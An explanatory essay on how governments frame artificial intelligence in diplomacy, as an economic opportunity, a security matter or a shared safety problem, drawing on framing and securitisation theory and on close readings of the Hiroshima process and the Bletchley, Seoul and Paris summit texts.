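# How governments frame artificial intelligence in diplomacy: economic opportunity, security matter or subject of safety cooperation

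## Three ways governments present AI to each other

Artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that builds systems able to write, program, recognise images and plan, has been a subject of diplomacy for about a decade. The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, rich democracies, began discussing it in 2016, when Japan held the chair. The number of speeches mentioning AI at the United Nations General Assembly's annual debate rose from two in 2017 to about 39 in 2023, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025). Governments now discuss AI at dedicated summits, in trade talks, in military alliances and in meetings between heads of state, but they disagree about whether it is mainly an economic opportunity, a security matter or a subject of safety cooperation.

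Governments can present AI in different ways partly because it has so many uses. Natorski classes it with the steam engine, electricity and the computer as a general-purpose technology, one that touches most of economic and political life. A minister could accurately discuss electricity in terms of factories, an enemy's attack on the grid or fire regulations, and AI gives ministers the same choice. In the opportunity framing, they present AI chiefly as a source of growth, investment, trade or development. In the security framing, they present it as a matter of national power, attack, misuse or rivalry. In the safety-cooperation framing, they present it as a source of shared risks that states should manage together.

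### What a framing contains

The concept of framing comes from the study of news. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, drew scattered uses of the word into one definition, in which to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", that is, easier to notice and remember. Through this selection, a text can define a problem, name its cause, judge it morally and propose a remedy. It need not do all four, and one sentence can do several. Entman's example was the Cold War framing of American foreign news, in which journalists presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy.

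What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, 22 per cent chose the certain one. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, so any claim that framing changes policy needs separate evidence.

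Applied to AI diplomacy, the four functions give this grid.

| | Opportunity framing | Security framing | Safety-cooperation framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Countries miss the growth that AI offers, or share it unequally | A rival or a hostile group gains a dangerous advantage | AI systems cause harm that crosses borders |
| Cause | Too little computing power, skill or capital; sometimes too much regulation | An adversary, named or implied | The technology, and the speed at which developers release it |
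| Judgement | Wide use is good; leaving countries behind is wasteful or unjust | Self-defence justifies restriction | States share a responsibility despite their rivalries |
| Remedy | Investment, exports, capacity-building | Export controls, trusted suppliers, military use of AI | Joint testing, exchange of information, common standards |
| Role of another state | Customer, investor or partner | Rival, or ally against a rival | Fellow manager of a risk |

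Capacity-building here means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI. Export controls are rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. In AI, they apply mainly to advanced chips.

The bottom row, chips, matters most in diplomacy. A government discusses price and delivery with a customer, but withholds chips from a rival. Governments managing a shared risk might want to count chips to know who can train the most capable models. Governments regularly treat another state in two of these ways in the same month, and then have to explain the inconsistency. The contrast between countries can be just as sharp. Davutoğlu's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* describes how, in July 2025, the Trump administration published a policy framework built on deregulation and technological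 supremacy, and within days China published its own, built around international cooperation.

Few official texts use only one of these framings, though. Natorski compared documents from the United Nations, the G7, NATO and other bodies and found that they typically pair opportunity with risk. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI for sustainable development does so, as does the Bletchley Declaration, which governments endorsed at the first AI summit in November 2023. Natorski also found that the drafters treat AI as inevitable and as the start of a new era. If that is right, none of the framings gives a state much language for proposing to do without some uses of AI.

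Diplomatic texts on AI so often mention both benefits and dangers that the presence of both reveals almost nothing about how a text frames the technology. The measures it proposes are a better guide. Praise for opportunity in a preamble commits no one to anything, while a paragraph that instructs ministers to draft testing standards or restrict sales gives them a specific task.

### Securitisation

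Governments that talk of security sometimes go further and claim a right to break the ordinary rules. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, called this securitisation and set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains the theory's parts with quotations from the book. An actor with authority, usually a government, declares that something with a claim to survival, such as the state, faces an existential threat. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor can use emergency measures that normal politics would not allow. Without that acceptance, the declaration is only a "securitising move".

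The theory treats declaring something a security threat as an act that changes its status, just as saying "I do" at a wedding makes a couple married. The level of danger does not by itself determine what governments treat as a security threat. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments have suspended civil rights over terrorism and not over traffic.

A security framing and securitisation differ in degree and in the measures they lead to. A ministry that pays for better locks on AI laboratories out of its normal budget uses a security framing. A government that declares a rival's AI a threat to national survival, and sets aside its usual trade rules for that reason, comes much closer to securitising the issue. Researchers have studied securitisation in both leading AI powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*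 (2025) analyses 25 speech acts to trace what drives the process in the United States and how it affects policy. Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) argues that Beijing securitises AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, and that old anxieties about technology and the security of the regime make this easier.

In diplomacy, governments also present AI to foreign governments, which can reject their framing. In 2025 China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, told a business forum that "some in the UK" risked "overstretching the concept of national security", as the newsletter AI Safety in China reported. Given Zeng's findings, the ambassador seems to have been objecting to the use of security language against China more than to security language itself.

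Buzan and his colleagues distrusted securitisation because it takes decisions away from courts and parliaments and worsens the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like preparations for attack and prompt others to take their own. Critics answer that some dangers, such as climate change, are grave enough to deserve emergency treatment. The same dispute applies to AI. People who think the most capable systems could cause a catastrophe will not find existential language exaggerated, and will say that the threat is to humanity rather than to one state. On that view, the exceptional measure might be cooperation between rivals. Securitisation can therefore appear outside the middle column of the grid, although governments have used it most readily there.

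### Safety, security and *anquan*

Much of the confusion comes from the terms "AI safety" and "AI security". AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, including accidents and loss of human control, and some governments also include deliberate misuse. AI security means protection against hostile use of AI and attacks on AI systems, though in some official texts it covers national security in general. A chatbot that mistakenly recommends a dangerous dose to a patient is a safety failure, while a spy copying a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is a security failure. A terrorist asking a model for help with a weapon falls under both terms, and governments have had to choose how to classify such cases.

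Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that it often blurs the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests abroad with a much wider set of concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to control of politically sensitive content. For example, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the title of a draft Chinese national standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, under the series heading "Cybersecurity Technology". The Chinese title uses *anquan* in both places. According to CSET, most of the standard concerns content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power.

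How much the Chinese state's idea of AI safety should worry foreign negotiators is open to dispute. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of it are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Sheehan and Singer give a more mixed picture of a framework that Chinese standards bodies released in September 2025. Its drafters kept political content on their list of risks, and content control has driven China's binding AI rules so far. But they also warned about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons knowledge and about systems escaping human control, and they proposed circuit breakers for extreme cases. The framework is non-binding guidance, but its overlap with Western concerns is in technical detail that would be unnecessary if it were only a slogan.

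Translation is only part of the difficulty. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China and finds that all three have converged on words such as safety, risk and accountability, while their rules remain far apart. Shared wording in a joint text is therefore weak evidence that governments have similar policies.

### How to read a diplomatic text

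Five questions bring out the framing of most official documents.

1. What do the authors call AI? An "engine of growth", a "strategic technology" and a "source of risk" already imply different remedies.
2. Whom do they address? They may speak to companies, to their own ministries, to allies or to a rival they do not name.
3. What remedy do they offer, and does it bind anyone? A declaration has political weight but no legal force.
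4. What do they leave out? A missing cause or a missing country is often deliberate.
5. Who signed, and who did not? A readout, which is one government's own summary of a meeting, has only one author, so the other side's version is worth finding.

The G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process is a good exercise because it is short and mixes framings. Japan started the process during its 2023 G7 presidency to agree common rules of conduct for developers of advanced AI. On 30 October 2023 the leaders issued the statement together with a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023).

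The G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) stresses the "innovative opportunities and transformative potential" of advanced AI systems in its first sentence. The second sentence turns to risk, with the leaders seeking to protect people and societies from harm and to defend "our shared principles", including democratic values and the rule of law. The phrase "our shared principles" implicitly marks out a group of like-minded states. Later, the leaders apply the adjectives "safe, secure, and trustworthy" to AI, covering safety and security without separating them.

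They call on AI developers to commit to the code and instruct their own ministers to finish a policy framework by the end of the year with the help of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich market democracies. They mention developing and emerging economies twice, once to say they should be consulted and once to say AI should close digital divides there. The remedy they propose is entirely voluntary safety cooperation, consisting of common guidance for developers, regular review and a welcome for the British summit at Bletchley Park two days later.

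The leaders' statement is cordial and contains almost no security framing. It does not say whether the risks come from careless companies, criminals, hostile states or the systems themselves, and it mentions neither China nor military use. Much of what is missing appears in an annex for engineers, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code asks developers to test for risks "whether accidental or intentional", including weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. A separate action covers protecting model weights against theft and insiders.

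The statement promises to benefit developing economies, but only the leaders of seven rich countries issued it. Japan has since brought in more governments. According to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the Friends Group of governments that support the process included 66 countries and regions by March 2026. Thirty-four of them came to that month's meeting in Tokyo, which the World Bank co-hosted. The agenda gave "social deployment", meaning the practical use of AI, as much prominence as governance, so the opportunity mentioned in the statement's opening sentence was now part of the programme of work.

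The OECD also runs a scheme under which organisations report how they apply the voluntary code. On 28 May 2026 it launched a second version, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report. The launch list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI but not Google, Anthropic or Meta, though submissions remain open. Public reports let outsiders compare what companies claim, which is more than most declarations achieve, but they do not oblige a company to change anything.

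### The main forums

Companies, academics and campaigners attend many of these meetings, but Natorski finds that states keep control of the agenda, the negotiation and the final text. Who convenes a forum is therefore a fair first guide to how it frames AI.

- AI summits (Bletchley Park 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026): the host government convenes; other governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society attend.
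- Hiroshima AI Process: the G7 and Japan convene; the Friends Group and a community of companies and other organisations take part.
- Global Partnership on AI: its members convene it with the OECD; ministers attend its council, which Singapore and South Korea co-chaired in New Delhi in February 2026, as GPAI (2026) reported.
- International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: its members convene it; government bodies that test AI take part, and the G7 has turned to them for help in comparing risk assessments, as Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports.
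- Council of Europe convention on AI: the Council convened the talks; its 46 members, observers including the United States and Japan, and six other states negotiated.
- United Nations General Assembly: the United Nations convenes; every member state may attend, and the United States with Morocco and China with Zambia lead separate groups of friends on AI.
- Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits: the Netherlands and South Korea launched them; about 80 countries have sent delegations, alongside industry and academics.
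- World AI Conference and World AI Cooperation Organization: China convenes; 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in July 2026, according to HSToday's *Beijing's Campaign to Define the AI Age*.
- Pax Silica, a partnership on the supply chain for AI: the United States convenes; governments that it invites attend.
- US–China intergovernmental dialogue on AI: the two heads of state agreed to it in Beijing in May 2026, as CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) notes; only the two governments take part.

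## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023 and AI as a shared safety problem

At the first global summit on AI, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, delegations from 28 countries and the European Union met the heads of leading AI companies. Two days earlier, the G7 leaders had issued their Hiroshima statement for like-minded democracies. The British hosts wanted a text that China would also endorse.

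### Why Britain called the summit

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, explained his reasons for the summit at the Royal Society in London six days before it opened. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could help terrorists and criminals. He said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI. He told people not to lose sleep over this last risk and admitted that some experts think it will never arise. But he thought leaders had to act because the consequences would be grave and many AI developers were themselves warning of it.

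British prime minister Rishi Sunak complained that AI companies were the only ones testing their models, "marking their own homework". He preferred building expertise inside government to passing a law, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Britain had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and he announced an AI Safety Institute, a public body that would examine and test new models.

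Sunak was also open about the economic motive. He said that if Britain led the world in safe AI, it would attract more of the jobs and investment that the technology brings. That June, he had told the industry in *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) that the country must act quickly to remain one of the world's technology capitals. He therefore presented AI to foreign governments as a safety problem and to investors as an economic opportunity, and he treated leadership on safety as a way to secure that opportunity.

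### Two risks out of many

The organisers limited the summit to "frontier AI", which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and a few narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction published before the event, they acknowledged that "AI safety" had no agreed definition and proposed a very broad one, covering deliberate and accidental harm, whether physical, psychological or economic, at any scale from one person to the whole world.

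The summit's organisers focused on two kinds of danger. One was misuse, such as a group using a model to prepare a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to align with human values and intentions. The organisers left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and existing international processes, naming the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima process.

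The choice also made the diplomacy easier. The organisers wrote of misuse "by non-state actors", so no delegation had to accuse another government or defend its own. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants noted military use as a risk, but it was not the main subject on either day.

### The invitation to China

Inviting Beijing was controversial in Britain, and for a time it seemed the prime minister might face criticism for the invitation without China attending. LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023) reported that on the day of his Royal Society speech he could not say with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would come, although Beijing had accepted. He argued that no serious strategy for AI could begin without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. This clearly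 reflects the safety-cooperation framing, in which a risk that crosses borders gives a government a reason to talk to a rival.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, and endorsed the Declaration. At the close of the summit, Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that some people had told him not to invite China and others that he could never get an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong".

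In the same speech, though, he announced a second agreement, on testing new models before release, and credited it to "like-minded governments" and companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the parties as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, but not China. The companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral AI, were American, British or French.

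China, Brazil, India and Indonesia endorsed the Declaration, but none of them is on the chair's list for the commitment on testing before release. Some accounts confuse the two, although the Declaration requires much less. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, praised Britain for persuading all four countries to join the testing commitment.

The testing group said it would check models for "critical national security, safety and societal risks", and its members planned to work with governments that had "aligned interests". Security language therefore entered the summit on its second day, when the guest list was smaller. There is a practical case for a smaller group, because officials who check whether a model can help someone build a weapon need sensitive knowledge about weapons, which few governments would share with a rival. Still, China had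 no part in the joint testing, although it had helped describe the danger.

### Reading the Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins by calling AI a source of "enormous global opportunities", as the G7 leaders had done. It turns to frontier AI only in its fourth paragraph, where the signatories accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attribute the danger to misuse and to problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system may not do what people intended. They are especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that make disinformation worse. The Declaration's main achievement is that China and the United States both signed the same statement acknowledging the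 risk of catastrophe.

The Bletchley Declaration addresses its signatories first, then the companies. It says that developers of frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and should be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but no government accepts a comparable duty.

Under the Bletchley Declaration, governments will build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks, and each will write its own risk-based policies, "recognising our approaches may differ". They also promise to support a network of research on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in total, including in the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The firmest commitments are to study the risks together and to meet, while each state remains free to decide how much to restrain its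 own companies.

The declaration gives benefits and development more space than the summit's title suggests. The signatories mention health, education, food security, clean energy and the United Nations' development goals. They also welcome policies that could help developing countries with capacity-building and "address the development gap", but they commit no money or computing power to this and set no deadline. Britain separately announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa with Canada, the United States, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and others.

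The Bletchley Declaration does not mention military AI, advanced chips, or the possibility that a state might misuse a model. It also takes no position on open models, which anyone can download and modify.

The Bletchley Declaration has a broad list of signatories for a text on so narrow a subject. The list includes every permanent member of the United Nations Security Council except Russia, as well as India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The African signatories are Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and the Latin American ones are Brazil and Chile. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

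### What the delegations wanted

On the summit's opening day, Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, gave her main speech at the United States embassy in London. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she agreed that AI-designed bioweapons and large cyberattacks demanded global action. She then asked whether losing a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm was not also "existential" for a pensioner. She asked the same about a woman whose partner threatens her with deepfake images and a father wrongly imprisoned after biased facial recognition. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

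In her speech, Harris deliberately challenged Britain's definition of AI safety. A White House official listed "Defining AI Safety" first among the speech's goals in a background note (The American Presidency Project, 2023). Harris also wanted Congress to legislate, arguing that some companies put profit before public wellbeing when government oversight is weak. She hoped American policies would serve as a model for the world.

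Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, stayed closer to the British agenda. She spoke of the "unique dangers of the most advanced AI" and recalled how the superpowers had cooperated in the nuclear age (Raimondo, 2023, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*). She announced an American AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, and promised a formal partnership with the British institute. This mattered because the testing group expected each government to ensure that models developed in its own country were evaluated. Most of the companies in the group were American, so the American government would have the largest share of the work.

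Wu Zhaohui emphasized access. He said large and small countries alike have "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to the official translation quoted by Reuters. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that his delegation asked for more representation of developing countries in AI governance. He also addressed the risks, calling for a testing and assessment system, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). But his claim to equal rights was also an argument against any rule that would keep advanced AI in a few countries, and it won China sympathy among states that had no frontier developer to regulate.

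Beijing had published its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October, and Chinese commentators presented the Declaration as a companion to it. China Daily (2023) found the two similar in spirit, citing the signatories' wish to see AI used "for good and for all". The Declaration covers development enough to support that reading, though its paragraphs on catastrophic harm had more influence on the later agenda.

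Jean-Noël Barrot, France's junior minister for digital affairs, defended open-source models as useful for transparency and democratic governance, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (2023). The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) records the objection that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities once it has been released. This dispute was between two European allies, France and the UK, and had nothing to do with China.

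At the time of the summit, the European Union was still negotiating the AI Act, a binding law that sorts uses of AI by risk. According to the UK government, participants discussed the Act alongside American voluntary measures, China's governance framework and Britain's planned approach, and several wanted voluntary commitments put on a legal footing "in due course". The Declaration accommodates both voluntary measures and binding law. Its signatories recommend a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which was the British position, and in the next sentence allow for "classifications and categorisations of risk", which fits the European law.

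### Whose problem was it?

Critics had objected to the agenda well before the delegates arrived. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had launched an industry body that July and defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Several people suspected that the definition was meant to postpone regulation and spare current products. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it "an undefinable moving-target term". The British definition was slightly better in this respect, because "match or exceed" includes the best models already on sale. It still left out nearly all the systems then used to decide who got a loan or a job interview.

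Non-profit organisations and trade unions also criticised the guest list in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, according to Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*. Some academics doubted the summit's subject. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), the engineer Lionel Tarassenko doubted that thinking about the long-term risks of AI would yield much, arguing that extrapolation often gives results no better than random.

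The government replied that a two-day meeting has to be small and that other forums were already handling the other harms. It had planned for about 100 participants, and about 150 came. It held four official preparatory events with learned societies and the technology industry, as well as other events. Participants also agreed that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on present ones. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, acknowledged that the summit had emphasized long-term risks and caused controversy, but judged it a substantive contribution to global governance. Cuéllar was even more positive, though his own institution, the Carnegie Endowment, had helped plan parts of the summit and had argued for testing before release.

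The reply answers the charge of neglect reasonably well, but it does less for poorer countries, because Britain referred the other harms to forums that are mostly clubs of rich states. The Global Partnership on AI, which India was about to chair, was a partial exception. Kenya could endorse the Declaration but had no seat in the testing group, which offered only to help developing countries build testing capacity "as appropriate". The companies accepted outside tests without any legal obligation to do so. Whether they gained or lost from the frontier agenda depended on whether laws would follow.

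### The report, the institutes and Seoul

The summit's most durable result was an agreement among the participating countries to support a "State of the Science" report. Sunak wanted something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give governments a common account of the science. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the work. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set out its terms: Bengio's team would summarise existing research on frontier AI, with advice from representatives of the participating countries, and make no policy recommendations. Governments that disagreed about regulation could support the report because it did not commit them to any policy.

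An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. A second edition came out in February 2026, this time without American support.

The British and American institutes grew in parallel, and in April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum between them. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo described it as the culmination of her promise at Bletchley. As the Seoul summit opened, she announced plans for a global network of such institutes, according to the US Department of Commerce. Her department had already said that the American institute would work with counterparts in "ally and partner nations", so the network also began among friendly countries. The British and American institutes have both since changed their names.

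South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The event's name no longer included "Safety", and leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI. The innovation agenda was partly industrial policy, since ministers also discussed low-power chips to limit AI's electricity use. The word "Inclusive" at least nominally addressed some of the complaints from Bletchley.

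The leaders who adopted the Seoul Declaration represented the same ten countries and the European Union as the Bletchley testing group. Ministers from a larger group of countries adopted a separate statement the next day. Compared with the Bletchley Declaration, the ministers' statement gained Mexico and New Zealand and lost Brazil, Ireland and China.

| Text | Date | Who backed it | China |
|---|---|---|---|
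| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and AI companies | No |
| Support for the scientific report | 2 November 2023 | 29 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | One company, Zhipu AI |
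| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No |

China's government supported the texts that described AI's risks but did not join those that organised work on them among America's partners. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, went further than its government by joining the commitments that companies made in Seoul. Other signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

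Those commitments were more specific than anything the governments had promised. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and to explain how it would keep its models below them. It would not develop or release a model if it could not do this. Each company chose its own thresholds, and no outside body could enforce the commitments. The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

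## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 and the turn to opportunity

France and India co-chaired the third AI summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The hosts chose a broad agenda of investment, jobs, energy and access to AI, with safety as one subject among several. They could have held a much smaller meeting to check on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in the Seoul commitments to publish by then.

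### What France changed

The Seoul summit had already dropped "Safety" from its name, and France now added "Action". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the EU's executive, the European Commission, explained the change on the second day in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*. She still called Paris the "third Summit on AI safety", but said the earlier summits had laid the groundwork and this one was "focused on action".

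More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley Park. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* lists its five themes as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The organisers put frontier risk, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley, under "trust in AI", along with discussion of the new *International AI Safety Report*.

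In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the Indian official Singh and the French official Verdier describe the working group that prepared the summit's governance theme. It included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society bodies, and met for seven months. Singh and Verdier list safety frameworks alongside ethics guidelines and technical standards.

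France kept some risks on the agenda. Anne Bouverot, Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, told delegates that AI's environmental path was "unsustainable". The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports that 91 partners, 37 of them technology companies, joined a coalition to address the problem. Trade unions, which had complained about the guest list at Bletchley, also took part, and Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union warned that AI could become another engine of inequality. In this respect Paris was closer than Bletchley to covering the "full spectrum" of risk, as Kamala Harris had asked in 2023. Misuse and loss of control received less attention than before.

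The French government also wanted to strengthen French and European AI. The summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called for systems that "preserve our sovereignty". The Élysée (2025), the French president's office, hoped that a coalition of European companies would prepare the ground for "tomorrow's international artificial intelligence champions". A few weeks earlier, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best, which made this ambition look more urgent and perhaps more attainable.

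### The money

Macron announced that private investors had pledged nearly €110 billion for AI in France. The United Arab Emirates was to supply €30 billion to €50 billion of this for a very large data-centre campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield was to supply another €20 billion.

Von der Leyen announced a larger sum, €200 billion. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), €20 billion of it would go into a fund for "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train the most complex models. The Brussels Times' *Von der Leyen launches EU's AI plan with €200 billion in investment* reports that a coalition of some 60 companies, including Airbus, Siemens and Spotify, had pledged €150 billion, and that the EU's own initiative added €50 billion. Business pledges therefore made up three-quarters of the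 total, all of which was a target rather than money spent.

The summit also produced Current AI, a foundation for open datasets and tools that serve the public. Its $400 million endowment was well under one per cent of the sum Macron announced for France. Governments mainly announced data centres in Paris, whereas at Bletchley they had mainly announced institutes and a report.

### Four speeches, four remedies

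JD Vance, the American vice-president, spoke at the summit on his first foreign trip in office. In Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he said his subject was "AI opportunity" and mentioned "AI safety" only as the name of an earlier conference. He said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He saw regulation as the main obstacle, especially European regulation such as the EU's privacy law and Digital Services Act. He wanted other governments to loosen their rules and buy American technology, and the world to build the power plants and chip factories that AI needs.

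Vance also argued that established companies ask for safety rules to keep smaller rivals out. Critics of the Bletchley agenda had also distrusted the large developers, but they thought the companies wanted to postpone regulation, so distrust of the same firms can lead to opposite policies.

Much of the speech framed AI as a security matter. Vance said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and that his government would block them, "full stop". He said that buying cheap, subsidised equipment from such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, though listeners widely took him to mean it. Countries that accepted his offer of partnership and bought American AI infrastructure were thus also expected to turn down America's rival.

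Macron agreed with Vance that Europe had been too slow, and called on the EU to simplify its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". He offered investors France's plentiful nuclear electricity. According to the University of Arizona's summary, Vance endorsed Macron's stress on opportunity. But they differed over who should benefit, and Macron hoped the investment would produce European companies able to compete with American ones.

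Von der Leyen spoke immediately after Vance. She proposed using public money to attract private investment, with shared computing centres modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. She promised to "cut red tape" but defended the AI Act, arguing that people must trust the technology before they will use it. "Safety is in the interest of business," she said, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2025). She ended by describing AI where "everyone collaborates and everyone benefits" as "our European way" (European Commission, 2025).

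Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, treated unequal access as the problem. He wanted governments to "democratise technology" and ensure that everyone could use it, above all in the Global South (developing countries). This also frames AI as an opportunity, but on this view contracts to buy AI are not enough, and the remedy has to include cheap computing power, open models and training.

All four leaders spoke of opportunity, but they had different aims. Vance wanted markets to open, Macron wanted capital, von der Leyen wanted investment under a common EU law, and Modi wanted the benefits shared.

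### Reading the statement

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* sets six priorities: making AI accessible; keeping it open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; encouraging innovation without market concentration; improving work; making AI environmentally sustainable; and coordinating international governance.

The most concrete measure is the public interest platform behind Current AI. A footnote in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists the platform's nine founders, five of them outside Europe (Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria). The signatories also welcome an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on its effects on jobs. In another footnote, they limit the statement to civil uses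 of AI and say earlier summits did the same.

The fifth of six paragraphs is about safety. In it, the signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They say nothing else about the company frameworks that were due in Paris. The only risk they promise to address is the risk to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see. They do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or frontier models.

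To make the change since Bletchley easier to see, the table shows how often each word occurs in the body of each document, excluding titles, footnotes and lists of signatories. The counts include plurals, compounds such as "risk-based" and words inside proper names such as "AI Safety Summit". The last column covers the G7 leaders' statement of June 2025 and its annex.

| Word | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Paris statement, February 2025 | G7 statement, June 2025 |
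|---|---|---|---|
| safety | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| risk | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| harm, harmful | 4 | 0 | 0 |
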